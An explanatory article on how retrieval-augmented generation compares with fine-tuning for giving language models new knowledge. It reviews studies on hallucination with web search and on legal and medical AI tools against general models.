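In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested how splitting articles into passages affects a model's answers to questions about 117 news articles. A small Llama 2 model did almost as well with the best-matching whole article as with the article known to contain the answer. Its accuracy dropped significantly when they gave it the five best-matching 512-token passages instead.

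When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and compares it with each passage:

score = q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. If q is (0.6, 0.8), a passage with d = (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one with d = (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the system ranks the first passage higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

Embedding search finds passages on the right topic, but the answer to a technical question may depend on one small detail. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) notes that users of software documentation often need an exact file path, setting or version number. The manual pages for two versions of a command may have almost the same embedding. Keyword search is better at matching an error code, but it can miss a passage about "myocardial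 infarction" when the user asks about a heart attack. Some systems therefore combine both methods.

The system then selects a few passages to put in the model's input. It needs to select enough to include the answer without adding too many distractions. According to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a search broad enough to find the relevant regulation inevitably returns irrelevant ones too, which can cause hallucinations. To reduce these, the paper uses RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on examples that mix the right passage with irrelevant ones. Some examples leave out the right passage, to teach the model not to invent evidence.

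Finally, the model writes an answer and cites the passages. It may misread them or fill gaps from memory. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also warns that a model given the wrong passage will quote it faithfully, so an answer can match its source exactly and still be wrong.

Retrieval can make answers worse when the model can already answer without it. Badhe and colleagues describe systems that try to detect long-tail questions and retrieve sources only for those.

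### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) tested both methods with the same information. For each question in PopQA, the test of facts about mostly obscure subjects, they took the opening summary of the subject's Wikipedia page. They either put this summary in the model's input or used a form of LoRA to fine-tune the model on machine-written questions and answers about it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of their 12 models.

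| Model | Unaided | Fine-tuned | Given the summary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion parameters) | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 chat (8 billion) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning added between 0 and 9 points, while supplying the summary added about 50 to 60. Combining the two methods helped the smallest of these models but slightly hurt Mistral, perhaps because fine-tuning made it worse at using the summary.

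These results assume a perfect search. The best real search method ranked the right summary first for only 59.4% of the questions. If a wrong passage neither helps nor harms, accuracy should be

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × m,

where r is the share of questions for which the search finds the right text, a is accuracy with that text and m is accuracy from memory. For Llama 3, this gives 0.594 × 81.3 + 0.406 × 32.5 = 61.5%, which is what Soudani and colleagues measured. The formula underestimates Mistral, at 56% compared with a measured 60%. Imperfect search therefore cost Llama 3 about 20 points, but retrieval still nearly doubled its accuracy.

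Soudani and colleagues also found that search worked better for obscure subjects than for popular ones, probably because fewer pages compete with the right one. But Badhe and colleagues warn that search systems can favour documents about common subjects. Both can be true, because a small, tidy collection has fewer competing pages than the open web.

The fine-tuning in that experiment was fairly light, and models usually learn a fact only after training on it in many forms. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested much more thorough training in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They had a model propose ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline, testing itself or linking a fact to prior knowledge, and then carry them out. This produced about 4 billion words of training text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B on obscure questions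 drawn from Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

| Method | Wikipedia facts | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Training on the original documents | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Training on machine-written questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading (general version) | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading (tailored to the test) | 66.3 | 25.2 |
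| Right documents supplied, no extra training | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, heavy training worked as well as supplying the right documents. This is the best result for training in any of these comparisons, partly because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model made poor use of the documents. A 70-billion-parameter chat model given the same documents scored 90.6%. In finance, training did much worse than supplying documents, which Lin and colleagues attribute to questions that require reasoning as well as recall.

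The training was also harder to scale than a search index. The Wikipedia documents made up only about 0.1% of the encyclopedia, and adding four or 16 times as many documents substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions. The researchers recovered the lost accuracy by training more aggressively and mixing in much more general text.

One newer comparison appears to favour fine-tuning over retrieval. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which came after the models' training data ended. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

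The fine-tuned model had an advantage, though, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its training questions from the same event descriptions that GPT-4 used to write the test questions. Fine-tuning therefore covered both the facts and the question format, while the model with retrieval saw only three worked examples. The result is good evidence for fine-tuning when the set of questions is fixed and predictable, but weaker evidence about open-ended questions, where a model has to write the answer itself.

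Results from engineering also depend on the kind of training. In a study by Sagor and colleagues, experts compared answers to 200 questions about 3D printing and judged Llama 3 8B more accurate with retrieval than without it on 75.5% of them. Fine-tuning on the raw documents produced a more accurate answer in only 5.6% of cases.

*Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for Japanese-style technical standards on rivers and sediment control.

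A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.92 there, while a general model with 20 billion scored 2.29. Retrieval from a network of linked facts raised the general model's score by only 0.33. The two models differed in size as well as training, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of either fine-tuning or retrieval.

### What web search fixes

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Search helped much less with the long answers in their own test, HalluHard. The table compares the results with search to the earlier hallucination rates, in percent.

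| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The large improvements were in research and medicine, where the models did worst without search.

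A claim fails this test if its reference is wrong or if the source does not support it. For example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that do not change over time.

The next table separates these failures for the research questions. The last row is the share of claims that had a correct reference but still lacked support, calculated by subtracting the wrong-reference rate from the overall hallucination rate.

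| Failure (% of claims) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Claim not supported by its source | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also halved the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that were unsupported despite having correct references, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2.

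The kinds of sources the models cited probably explain some of this difference. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Claude's rate may therefore be lower because its sources were easier to read. A researcher who needs a paper's detailed findings might not get the same benefit.

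The remaining errors are also harder for a user to catch, because checking a claim against a real paper means reading it, while a title search is enough to reveal that a paper does not exist.

### Do legal research tools do better?

Legal publishers own large collections of cases, statutes and commentary, so their tools should be a good test of specialist sources. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations from Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 but far more often than the vendors had promised.

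Magesh and colleagues registered their plan before running the test, which makes it harder to choose a flattering or damaging analysis afterwards. But they first released their results in 2024, and both the tools and general models have changed since. Most of the legal questions in HalluHard come from this study. On those questions, about a third of the claims from the two general models with search failed, but that figure cannot be compared directly with the 17–33% because it counts claims.

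In October 2025, the company Vals AI published a newer test that compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that law firms helped to develop the questions, and that graders assessed accuracy, the quality of the legal sources and whether an answer was ready to send to a client.

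LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both the legal products and ChatGPT matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, so a specialised legal product is not necessary to reach that standard on questions like these. The test does not show whether the products studied by Magesh and colleagues have improved, because all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make legal products look better than they are.

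Thomson Reuters has since built its own model, Thomson. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, report that it performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 on a range of legal and general tests. Both authors work for the company. The results are early and cover only the model, so they do not measure how often the finished research tool will cite a case wrongly.

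### Two medical studies with opposite results

Medical tools have had more direct comparisons with general models. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), the medical tool OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, compared with 2–10% for general models. A third kind of system, ChatRWD, reached 58% by running new analyses of patient data, but the researchers had limited the questions to ones it might be able to answer, which gave it an advantage.

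The June 2026 evaluation by Feng and colleagues was much larger. It used 620 real questions from physicians, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons,

averaged over a system's three opponents. OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

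Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their direct comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. The gap between these percentages does not measure a difference in error rates. When the researchers counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points. The median rating took about two minutes, so most physicians probably relied on what they already knew and did not check the sources.

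OpenEvidence's own users supplied the 620 questions. The company emailed the surveys to 12,000 physicians, 1.2% of whom completed them, and paid those who took part. The risk of bias is lower because none of the researchers worked for the company, they set the analysis plan in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points.

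Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* the same month. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical reference tool, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used exam questions, HealthBench conversations and 100 questions based on real physician queries (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Three physicians from a panel of 12 judged each answer in the last set. The general models outperformed the clinical tools on all three sets.

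Those real queries came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, according to Feng and colleagues. So in each study, the kind of product that supplied the questions also performed better. Clinicians may well send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician, told Spichak that he looks up simple evidence such as a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If other physicians do the same, questions from OpenEvidence's users would more often suit a reference tool, and questions from ChatGPT's users would more often suit a general model.

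But the origin of the questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the *Nature Medicine* study as 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini and 62.6% for OpenEvidence. In Feng and colleagues' study, however, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The studies used different versions of GPT and Claude, but both included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

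The scoring method is a likely reason for the difference. A panel of three AI models scored the HealthBench answers in the *Nature Medicine* study, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers they preferred. Answer length could also matter, because GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

The source of the questions may still account for part of the gap. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' questions, which fits this explanation, although the margins of error overlap. The *Nature Medicine* researchers have not released their full set of real queries, so nobody outside the team can yet test the same systems on both sets with the same physicians judging the answers.

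OpenEvidence has called for the journal to retract that study. It alleges that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and failed to disclose this conflict of interest. The researchers told Spichak that they stand by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests. Both studies have a disputed or commercial connection to a product. Both also measure the quality of answers, which may differ from their effect on patients.
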